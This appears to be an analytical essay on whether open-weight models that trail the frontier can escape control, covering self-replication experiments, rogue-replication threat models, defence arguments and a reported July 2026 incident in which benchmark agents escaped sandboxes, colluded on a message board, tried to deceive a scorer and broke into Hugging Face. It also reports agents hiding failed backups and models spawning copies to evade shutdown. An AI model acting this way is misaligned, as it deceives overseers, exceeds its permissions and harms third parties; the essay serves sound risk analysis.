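The table also covers only the newest open model at each date. The distributor's agent runs on weights from autumn 2025, when the best open models trailed by about three months, so a year later it is roughly fifteen months behind. At the example's rate, it can handle tasks about 7% as long as those a frontier model can handle. Better harnesses or further training can close some of that gap. Z.ai, for example, produced GLM-5.3 by further training the base model that underlies GLM-5.2, according to Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026). Without such improvements, the agent would have almost no chance in a conflict with a current model, but it would still leave failed backups out of its reports.

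### Will the gap last?

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects American closed labs "to clearly draw ahead", though he admits they haven't yet. He is surprised that their lead did not grow in late 2025 and early 2026, since they have much more computing power for training and research. He still expects it to grow, mostly for economic reasons. He thinks Chinese open-weight labs will have trouble raising money, perhaps as soon as late 2026, and that their models will show the effect three to nine months later. Closed labs can also learn from daily users of their coding agents, which open labs can't easily do. He adds that closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks measure poorly.

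Some of the evidence from autumn 2026 fits his forecast. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. The US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and closed labs had made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) harder. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best closed model 65.

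According to Mozilla, the same index put the best open model three points behind on 1 September. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index between the two measurements so that labs cannot train on most of the test, which means the two gaps are not strictly comparable. If the new test accounts for part of the change, that supports Epoch's suspicion that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. Raschka's 93-day gap, from a week or so later, shows no such widening. One explanation is that a jump at the frontier immediately opens a large gap in points, while the gap in months grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

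Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the usefulness of open models had recently increased more than benchmarks suggest. They claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1, released in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

A wider gap would strengthen both sceptical arguments, but only to a degree, because Lambert also expects businesses to use open models increasingly for repetitive automation, whatever happens at the frontier. If both his forecasts are right, open models will become less able to win a contest with the best closed ones, and more companies will run agents like the distributor's.

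### Four objections and the record of 2026

Dickson's 2025 paper *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* raised four objections to the warning argument. Labs might not disclose what they saw, experts might not agree that it was alarming, other labs might keep releasing models, and governments might not step in. Models' hacking abilities tested all four objections in 2026, although people were mostly alarmed that criminals might misuse those abilities, rather than that models might misbehave by themselves.

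The labs disclosed more than Dickson feared they would. He had pointed out that even Anthropic, whose commitments were probably the strongest, promised only summaries for deployed models and nothing about models still in development. Yet Anthropic advertised the hacking ability of Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April, and Z.ai publicly warned about GLM-5.3 in August. Disclosing an ability also makes a product look powerful, though, and a lab has more to lose by admitting that its model deceived staff or tried to escape. OpenAI did publish a report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had been investigating the breach itself, so we can't tell from this case whether a lab would report an incident that nobody outside the lab had noticed.

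People disagreed about what the April models meant. AISI called the jumps among the largest it had observed, and they prompted international warnings. But writing in *Interconnects* the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert dismissed the reaction against open weights as "misguided" fearmongering. He argued that it turned many unknowns into one simple policy, which could itself make computer systems less secure. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

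Experts would probably find it harder to agree on whether a model is misaligned than on whether it can carry out attacks. They can count the attacks a model completes, but signs that it is scheming are open to interpretation. Dickson quotes the AI control researcher Buck Shlegeris, who watched experts fail to agree on what a California AI bill said and doubted that they would quickly agree on anything more confusing.

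The other developers kept releasing. The table lists the main open-weight models that followed Mythos Preview, up to the end of August.

| 2026 | Release | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (closed) | One of the largest jumps AISI had seen |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 (closed) | Likewise |
| 24 April | DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro | Level with a closed model from five months earlier on short tasks (AISI) |
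| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February (CAISI) |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3, with weights to follow by 27 July | Ahead of GLM-5.2, far behind the leading closed models (The Decoder) |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos Preview on one benchmark (Kumari) |

Less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, a developer released an open model that came close to it on at least one test. Z.ai came nearest to holding back. On 14 August it said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release, and then published them. So the warning did change one developer's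 behaviour, but it only delayed the release. Dickson had argued that one developer is enough to defeat the plan, since the world runs roughly the same risk from one powerful open model as from several. In 2026 there were several, and Mozilla notes that a major US lab returned to open weights over the summer.

Governments did not stop the releases either. The White House set up a voluntary framework to review some closed models for cyber risk, but the framework did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Mozilla reported that by September, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Lambert thinks such bans are impossible to carry out, because if the US banned open models above some size, another country would train and publish them.

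Dickson agrees that rules would have to apply worldwide, and adds that weights can leak. He relied on an older Epoch estimate that open models trailed by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months, and he already thought that too short for international regulation. Epoch's later estimate is four months. If Tom's Hardware is right that the gap is nine months, that is still shorter than the year Dickson thought too short.

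Events in 2026 counted against the version of the warning argument in which labs see a danger and open releases then stop. A defender could reply that not banning anything was reasonable, because nothing catastrophic had happened by the end of that year, and that governments would move faster if a closed model tried to seize power. The defender may be right, but governments would still have to agree on the evidence, then negotiate and enforce a rule in several countries, all within months. The record gives little reason to expect that.

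Alexander's version requires only that people use the months to prepare. AISI similarly describes the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences. People can do this without anyone agreeing to stop releasing models, so the four objections are much weaker against this version.

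Closed models can also show only what models of a given strength are able to do, not whether a particular open model has a hidden flaw. Such a flaw is a propensity, which depends on how the developer trained that model. Even if Claude or GPT never omits failed steps from its reports, an open model with the same benchmark scores might. The closed models' four-month lead would not have helped the distributor's staff find the fault in their model.

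### Small accidents as warnings

Some people who follow AI safety argue that weaker open models will cause small disasters that alert the public before anything worse arrives. Thousands of people run an open model in ways its developer never tried, including criminals who push it as hard as they can, so its dangerous abilities are discovered early. A closed model may seem safe only because the company's staff never gave it a bad enough instruction. On this view, steady releases of open models a little below the frontier are useful, because governments tend to act only after something has gone wrong.

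The argument has a clear advantage over the version that relies on labs. An accident in the world has victims and witnesses, so the public doesn't depend on a company to disclose it, which answers part of Dickson's first objection. Here, though, a larger gap is worse, because the further open models fall behind, the later their accidents come. With a gap of nine months, the closed frontier may be well past the level at which the lesson would have been useful.

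The warnings also have to change what people do. In August 2026, Axios reported, security researchers found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 about two weeks later. This is weak evidence because it is only one case over a short period, and a more damaging attack might have had more effect. But this attack, like most of the cases people cite, was misuse. It showed the public what people could do with the models, without showing whether the models would misbehave on their own.

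Accidents from misalignment may be harder to learn from than intrusions, which attract investigators. If the distributor loses a day's records after a disk failure, its staff will probably blame the disk. Even if they find that the agent had concealed the failed backup, they have no particular reason to report it, and the model's developer can't see what happens on a private server. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers often have trouble tracking how widely people use open-weight models and with what effects. A hundred companies could have the same accident without anyone connecting the cases. If someone does suspect the model, open weights help because any researcher can download the model and test it for the fault.

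## What can a weaker model do once nobody controls it?

An open model that trails the frontier by four to seven months would probably lose a contest with the best closed models, but it could cause some harms without beating them if it were skilled enough. Self-replication is the most useful of these harms to examine because it could turn a flawed program into one that nobody controls. An agent replicates itself when it copies its weights and software to another machine and starts the copy there. The distributor's staff can stop their agent by switching off a server, but any copy it had already started on a stranger's machine would keep running.

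To copy itself to another computer, the agent has to break into one or pay for one, move some very large files, and install the software that runs a model. A competent system administrator does the last two as routine work, so the agent may be good enough without being the best in the world. In 2026, researchers measured fairly directly which models were good enough.

### Palisade's experiment

Earlier experiments gave the agent access to the machine it was meant to copy itself to, so it did not have to break in. In one of them, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba copied itself in 70% of attempts. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, then ran more than 1,000 trials in which an agent had to break into a test server and leave a working model there (Air, Volkov et al., 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

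Most trials used two simulated machines joined by a private network. One held the agent, and the other ran a small web application with a deliberate security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and install a complete copy of a model, including the weights, the program that runs them and the harness. The agent got no human help after that. A trial counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

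Air and colleagues had an open model's agent break in and then launch another agent, with a fresh working memory, to do the copying, while a closed model's agent did both jobs itself. Because outsiders cannot get a closed model's weights, the closed agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
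|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed, November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
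| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed, November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed, March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

With refusals excluded, the small Qwen3.6-27B was level with GPT-5.4, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B did better than every closed model from 2025. These comparisons rest on few trials. The 95% confidence ranges are about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4, so either could be clearly better than the other. The ranges for Qwen3.5-122B (10% to 33%) and Opus 4 (2% to 18%) also overlap. Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the rest.

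The open models won by copying and installing the weights more reliably, not by hacking better. Opus 4 broke into the server in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Qwen3.6-27B broke in only 28 times out of 48, but 16 of those break-ins ended in a working copy. The extra agent, with its fresh memory, may account for part of Qwen's advantage in copying and installing. Air and colleagues say that when a run failed after the extra agent launched, the usual cause was a full working memory or a file transfer that timed out, rather than a lack of ability.

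### From one copy to a chain

If a model's copy cannot copy itself again, it leaves only one more machine to clean up. To test whether copies could spread further, Air and colleagues started with servers on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and had each copy attack a new server with a different security flaw. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 9% of runs against the next server and 6% against the one after that.

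They also ran one chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, giving Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The agent broke into the next machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the copy, which then did the same. The chain crossed all four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. At a success rate of 33% per step, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so a single chain shows that this can happen but not how often it would.

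A model with a low success rate can still spread, because each copy can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a copy makes k attempts before somebody stops it, it produces k × p new copies on average, and the number of copies grows if k × p is greater than one. At a 19% success rate, a copy needs about 5 attempts to replace itself, and at 6% it needs about 16. If refusals count as failures, the last stage succeeded in only 6 of 421 runs, so a copy would need about 70 attempts. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts took as long, 70 attempts in a row would take 1.5 to 3 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to notice an intrusion, but whether defenders would stop a spreading agent also depends on other factors.

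This calculation assumes that the agent never runs out of suitable servers, which is probably its weakest assumption. A target needs graphics processors with enough memory to run the model, and few internet-facing servers have them. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are also reachable and vulnerable is likely to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test whether the agent could find them. The prompt named the target, and in the four-machine chain the researchers had set up each machine so that the same name led to the next one.

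### How far the results carry

The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and none of the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion alarms that a real company might use, and the login details were stored where real applications rarely leave them. The success rates are therefore closer to an upper bound for these models on real servers, unless somebody improves the models or their harnesses. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune the prompts to a particular open model.

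Leaving out refusals makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 runs, often describing the task as unauthorised access, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. Excluding refusals is fair when measuring what the model could do, since anyone can remove an open model's refusals by fine-tuning. The refusals were also inconsistent, as the same model never refused at the next stage of the chain but refused 78% of the time at the stage after that. Refusals are mildly reassuring about the risk of an accident, because a model that usually declines a break-in when asked seems unlikely to start one unprompted.

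Open models can copy themselves more easily than closed ones because their weights are already public. The closed agents in the experiment installed somebody else's model. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer and then find the specialised hardware that the largest models need. In some runs with an open model, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across, although nobody had suggested this. Qwen3.6-27B also runs on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A weaker open model may therefore escape control more easily than a much stronger closed one.

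### Small models in good harnesses

Palisade's servers had simple flaws that the researchers had planted. Finding flaws in real software is harder, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at this. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks models behind the frontier can do it too. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, on his blog Schneier on Security, reports that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. Schneier concludes that many models could have carried out July's attack on Hugging Face.

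He gives no details of Aisle's test. Air and colleagues, who cite Aisle's own *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, claim only that small open-weight models in well-built harnesses can match frontier models on some offensive tasks. This narrower claim is safer to rely on. Even if Aisle matched every finding, it did so after Anthropic had announced them, and confirming a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than searching unfamiliar code that may not contain one.

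The harness matters for a rogue agent as well. Palisade's agents copied their harness along with the weights, so each copy would keep whatever ability a good harness adds to a small model. But people built those harnesses, and an agent deployed to process a distributor's invoices would start with a harness designed for invoices.

### Would an open model try it unprompted?

Palisade's agents replicated because the researchers told them to. The evidence on whether an open-weight model would do so by itself is thinner and older. The most direct comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *AgentDecept*. The researchers gave 21 versions of open and closed models the job of running an online service on a cluster, a group of machines that share work. The instructions never mentioned copying.

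In one test, the service received too many requests, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process shut down copies of it. The agent's instructions had warned that the cluster might do this to free resources. Each model took each test ten times. Starting some extra copies is a reasonable response to either problem, so Zhang and colleagues counted only the trials in which an agent started more copies than the task required.

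| Model | Too many requests | Threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B (open) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning (open) | 100% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 10% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini (closed) | 60% | 30% |

Open models started unnecessary copies more often than closed models in one test and less often in the other. Among the thirteen model versions in the main results for both tests, the open ones started more copies than necessary in 51 of 80 trials when there were too many requests, compared with 7 of 50 for the closed ones. Under the threat of shutdown, the open ones did so in 19 of 80 trials and the closed ones in 30 of 50. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in the first test but did in nine of ten trials in the second. Either test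 alone would mislead a buyer about which kind of model is safer.

The shutdown results for all 21 versions come from a later report by an overlapping team, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In these tests, the closed models started too many copies in 38 of 60 trials and the open ones in 29 of 150. The results for Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning are swapped between this report and the paper by Zhang and colleagues. The risk scores that Zhang and colleagues calculated fit Liu's version, in which the model started too many copies in 70% of trials without reasoning and 40% with it.

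Capability explains part of the difference. The effective response to the threat of shutdown was to set up a separate service that the automatic process did not touch. Zhang and colleagues call this an escape. The closed models escaped in 19 of 60 trials and the open models in 6 of 150. Several open models kept adding copies to the service that was being shut down, which achieved nothing. The open models' better record therefore reflects weaker skills as much as better behaviour, and newer open models are more skilled.

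The agents only added copies within a cluster they already ran on, with permission to use its controls, which is far from escaping onto the internet. The closed models stayed on their developers' servers, so a "copy" of Claude was a copy of the program that called Claude. It is also unclear whether the agents misbehaved. Their instructions were to take appropriate measures to keep the service available, and escaping did that, even though it overrode the decision to reclaim the machines.

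A variation on the first test is better evidence of misalignment because Zhang and colleagues told four models not to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding copies and o4-mini added them in only two of ten trials, but Qwen3-32B without reasoning still added them in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their results list Claude Sonnet 4 as adding copies in all ten trials, though never more than the task required. By those results, an open model and a closed one both ignored the instruction in most trials. When the researchers also warned the models that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini added copies in three trials instead of two. They treat this as a sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

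Outside such set-ups, attempts are rare. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In one exception, Claude 3 Opus, also a closed model, copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers fine-tuned it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in a control condition was 0.5%.

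The replication tests include no model newer than May 2025, so they can't show how the open models of 2026 would behave. Tests from 2026 do cover current open models, but they measure misleading reports, and they too showed no consistent difference between open and closed models. When an agent leaves failures out of its reports, as the distributor's did, that is not evidence that it tends to copy itself.

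Fine-tuning makes it harder to know how likely an open model is to misbehave. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when just 1% to 5% of their training data was misaligned examples. Tests of the original release are therefore a poor guide to how the fine-tuned versions in use will behave.

### Rogue replication as a chain

In November 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists the abilities involved: obtaining computing resources, copying weights to new servers, and adapting to obstacles such as shutdown attempts. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

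A rogue agent needs all of these abilities. The weights first have to leave the developer's control, which for an open model happens on the day of release. The agent then needs computers, which it can steal, as in Palisade's experiment, or pay for. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested the abilities separately, from obtaining resources to staying in place. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Palisade tested breaking into a server and starting a copy there as one continuous task. The evidence is weakest for the last ability, surviving while people try to remove the agent, because Palisade's experiment included no attempts to remove it.

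Paying for computers may be the more worrying route because it requires no vulnerable servers. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) called this kind of agent an under-discussed threat and warned of a point of no return. Segerie reasoned that if a processor costs a dollar an hour, an agent that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and save towards a copy. Each copy can do the same, so the number grows until something limits it.

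The leading developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their policies. Anthropic once listed it as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, then demoted it to a checkpoint, and had removed it from the triggers by version 3.0 of its policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### Surviving is not the same as causing a catastrophe

The best-known reply to Segerie's post is a comment by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thinks the threat is overrated for any AI that is roughly as capable as people or slightly more so. He argues that a rogue agent would operate on the fringes of society and spend its effort avoiding the people trying to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading labs with far less computing power. If it began spending large sums, it would attract the police. Ngo is much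 more concerned about the millions of other AI systems, some perhaps misaligned, that companies would be running on far more sensitive work. He concedes that a superintelligent AI could overcome these obstacles.

Ngo also says that researchers began testing for replication as a proxy, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and that others later mistook the proxy for the danger itself. If so, Palisade's results matter mainly as a sign of how capable open models are in general.

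The people who answered Ngo disagreed mostly about the size of the threat. One argued that rogue AIs at about human level might be very hard to eliminate, because untracked processors are scattered around the world and the agents could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, like an insurgency. But this person did not claim that the agents could hold even 5% of the world's processors, or that these survival skills alone would let them take over. Another worried more about a future in which the labs deliberately slow down and the rogue agents do not, and guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make such a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also cut off the rogue agents' access to computing power.

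Barnett, who worries about AI far more than most people, concedes much of Ngo's point, writing that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. He is concerned about a system that can both replicate and cause a catastrophe, because it might be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. He cites a RAND report that considered high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the whole internet as ways to stop such a system, and he doubts that even those would be certain to work.

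Ngo's reply is convincing about takeover, where a rogue agent has to outcompete the labs and governments around it, but it does much less to rule out a large accident. Computer worms are already a routine problem, even though they only spread and do not improve. An agent like Palisade's could do more than a worm because it can look for new flaws in systems it has never seen. It could do damage without keeping up with anyone, as long as enough poorly defended machines remained. However, nobody has shown that a current open model can find such machines by itself or last long on them, and the strong results all come from agents following instructions.

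Ngo also assumes that a rogue agent must improve itself with its own resources. But other people keep publishing better open models, and some of Palisade's agents already fetched weights from a public site. An agent that replaced its own weights with each new release would stay only as far behind the frontier as open models are, without doing any research. It might not stay rogue, though, because a replacement without the hidden flaw might stop. In Palisade's chain, the prompt was copied along with the weights, so new weights would have received the same instructions, but an agent that went wrong by accident would have no such prompt to pass on.

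## Would defenders with stronger models win?

Once people notice a rogue agent on their machines, they will try to remove it. The defence argument assumes that they will have better models than the agent, and that the side with better models will win. Events in 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions. In July AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and from April AI developers gave selected defenders early access to models unusually good at finding security flaws.

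### When a stronger defender wins

The offence-defence balance, or how hard attack is compared with defence, limits what a better model can achieve. Even a fairly weak defender will usually cope if it can undo an hour of an attacker's work in ten minutes, but a much stronger one can still lose if that takes ten hours. A better model helps in both cases, but how much depends on the kind of harm.

A stronger model helps defenders most when their job is to find and fix faults before an attacker finds them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls Firefox's code and sends out the updates itself, so it could use a better model directly to make the browser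 safer.

A stronger model helps defenders less when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a company's software contains 100 unknown flaws. The company uses its model to find and fix 90% of them, while an attacker's weaker model finds 30%. If the two models' discoveries are unrelated, the attacker knows on average three flaws that the company missed, and the chance that the attacker knows none is only about 5% (0.97^100). The company would have to find and fix 99% of the flaws to raise that chance to 74%.

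Much depends on whether the discoveries really are unrelated. If the weaker model finds only the easier flaws, the stronger one will probably find all of those too, leaving the attacker with nothing. There is some evidence of overlap. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private list for reporting security flaws "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026, as researchers using the same AI tools kept finding the same flaws. But an open model in an unusual harness might search in different places.

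A single mistake can get an attacker inside a network caught, as long as someone acts on the alarm it sets off. If an intruder needs ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm, it gets through unnoticed about 35% of the time (0.9^10). OpenAI recommends several independent layers of security for much the same reason in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in.

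When many parties each have to act, the danger lasts until the slowest have done so. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker perfectly imitate a bank's website. wolfSSL now has a patch, but manufacturers that built the library into their products still have to issue updates, and owners have to install them.

A stronger defender is also little use after irreversible harm. If an intruder publishes a hospital's patient records, a good model may find the way in and close it within an hour, but the records stay public.

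### The case for the defenders

The best-known argument that defenders would win comes from a 2024 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defending open models. In a passage reproduced in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, he argued that as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power could "check bad actors with less compute".

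Alexander and Kokotajlo's argument depends on defenders having better models, but Zuckerberg's doesn't. If both sides run the same model, the side with more processors can run more copies for longer, which lets it search more code and read more logs. Zuckerberg was writing about people who misuse AI, but a rogue agent would have even less computing power, because it has to steal or rent every processor it uses.

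A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* found a similar idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. As the commenter reads it, the only lasting barrier is the computing power needed to run models, which open weights do not supply. But the commenter also noted that someone who wants clear instructions for a dangerous weapon, and a little help with laboratory errors, needs very little computing power. Zuckerberg's argument therefore holds for harms that grow with the number of agents at work, such as a large hacking campaign, but not for harms that a single copy can cause.

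Zuckerberg's emphasis has since changed. In August 2026 he criticised rival labs for building AI mainly for companies and governments, arguing that if those labs lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" (eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported him saying that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. His 2024 and 2026 positions are compatible if he wants institutions to have more computing power but not exclusive use of the best models. Still, the institutional advantage that reassured him in 2024 is close to what he warned against in 2026.

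The control researcher who answered Dickson's 2025 post also expected aligned or controlled models to compete with misaligned ones. This competition could work even if nobody located the rogue agent. If well-behaved systems do most of the paid work and use most of the processors, a rogue agent can get less money and computing power, and if they do research faster, they can develop new defences sooner. But this takes time, and it does little against an agent that needs few resources to do damage.

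### Why good AI might still fail to protect people

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, assumes for the sake of argument that powerful, well-behaved AGIs exist. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He concludes that in many scenarios the good AGIs would still fail to stop the bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack resources. He also thinks it may be necessary to prevent bad AGIs from being created at all.

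Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remedies he considers feasible are drastic. They include forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible (meaning that they do not let people correct them or switch them off), and building a massive defence system. Few people who worry about misalignment would accept the second remedy, because it gives up human control over the defender to keep control of everything else.

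His problem of trust already exists on a small scale. A company that does not fully trust its defensive AI will make it ask permission before it shuts down a server or revokes a password, while the intruder's agents act without asking. The July intruders worked through a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one improvement that serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

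The law restricts defenders too. In the United States, Britain and many other countries, breaking into someone else's computer is a crime even if an attacker is using it. The FBI got a court's permission before it deleted hackers' software from hundreds of private email servers in 2021. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a container belonging to a customer of another cloud company as a relay, and stored files in somebody's account on a different service. Hugging Face could clean its own machines but depended on the owners to clean the others.

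Governments could change these laws or authorise an official AI to act across borders. Kokotajlo expects the leading AI to carry out first strikes on serious rivals, which seems to require a step like this. Otherwise the AI would have to break the law, and an AI that breaks the law whenever it judges this necessary would be hard to trust.

Byrnes wrote about AGIs, and his argument applies less strongly to the open models of 2026. Ordinary security measures may be enough to stop an agent that struggles with a week's work. His list of obstacles is still useful, because the Hugging Face incident involved several of them even though the AI systems were far from AGI.

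### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face maintains a large public collection of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally prevent its models from hacking, because it wanted to see their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

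Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). On 8 July, one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and left a message for other agents on a server shared by the sandboxes. Within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary of an inquiry by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. But some agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scoring software would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent the following days trying to deceive it.

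The agents broke out onto the internet and looked for help. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks, and found login credentials that its users had accidentally made public. From 11 to 13 July they combined these with previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The motive they gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

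Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent paused for that reason, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also found that the attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because its own version of the scoring software never checked how agents had obtained their flags.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5%.

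Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. Its staff then had to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

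Hugging Face's staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also helped them decipher most of the commands that the agents had disguised. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or published software.

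When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's network started an investigation, and on 20 July staff found credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

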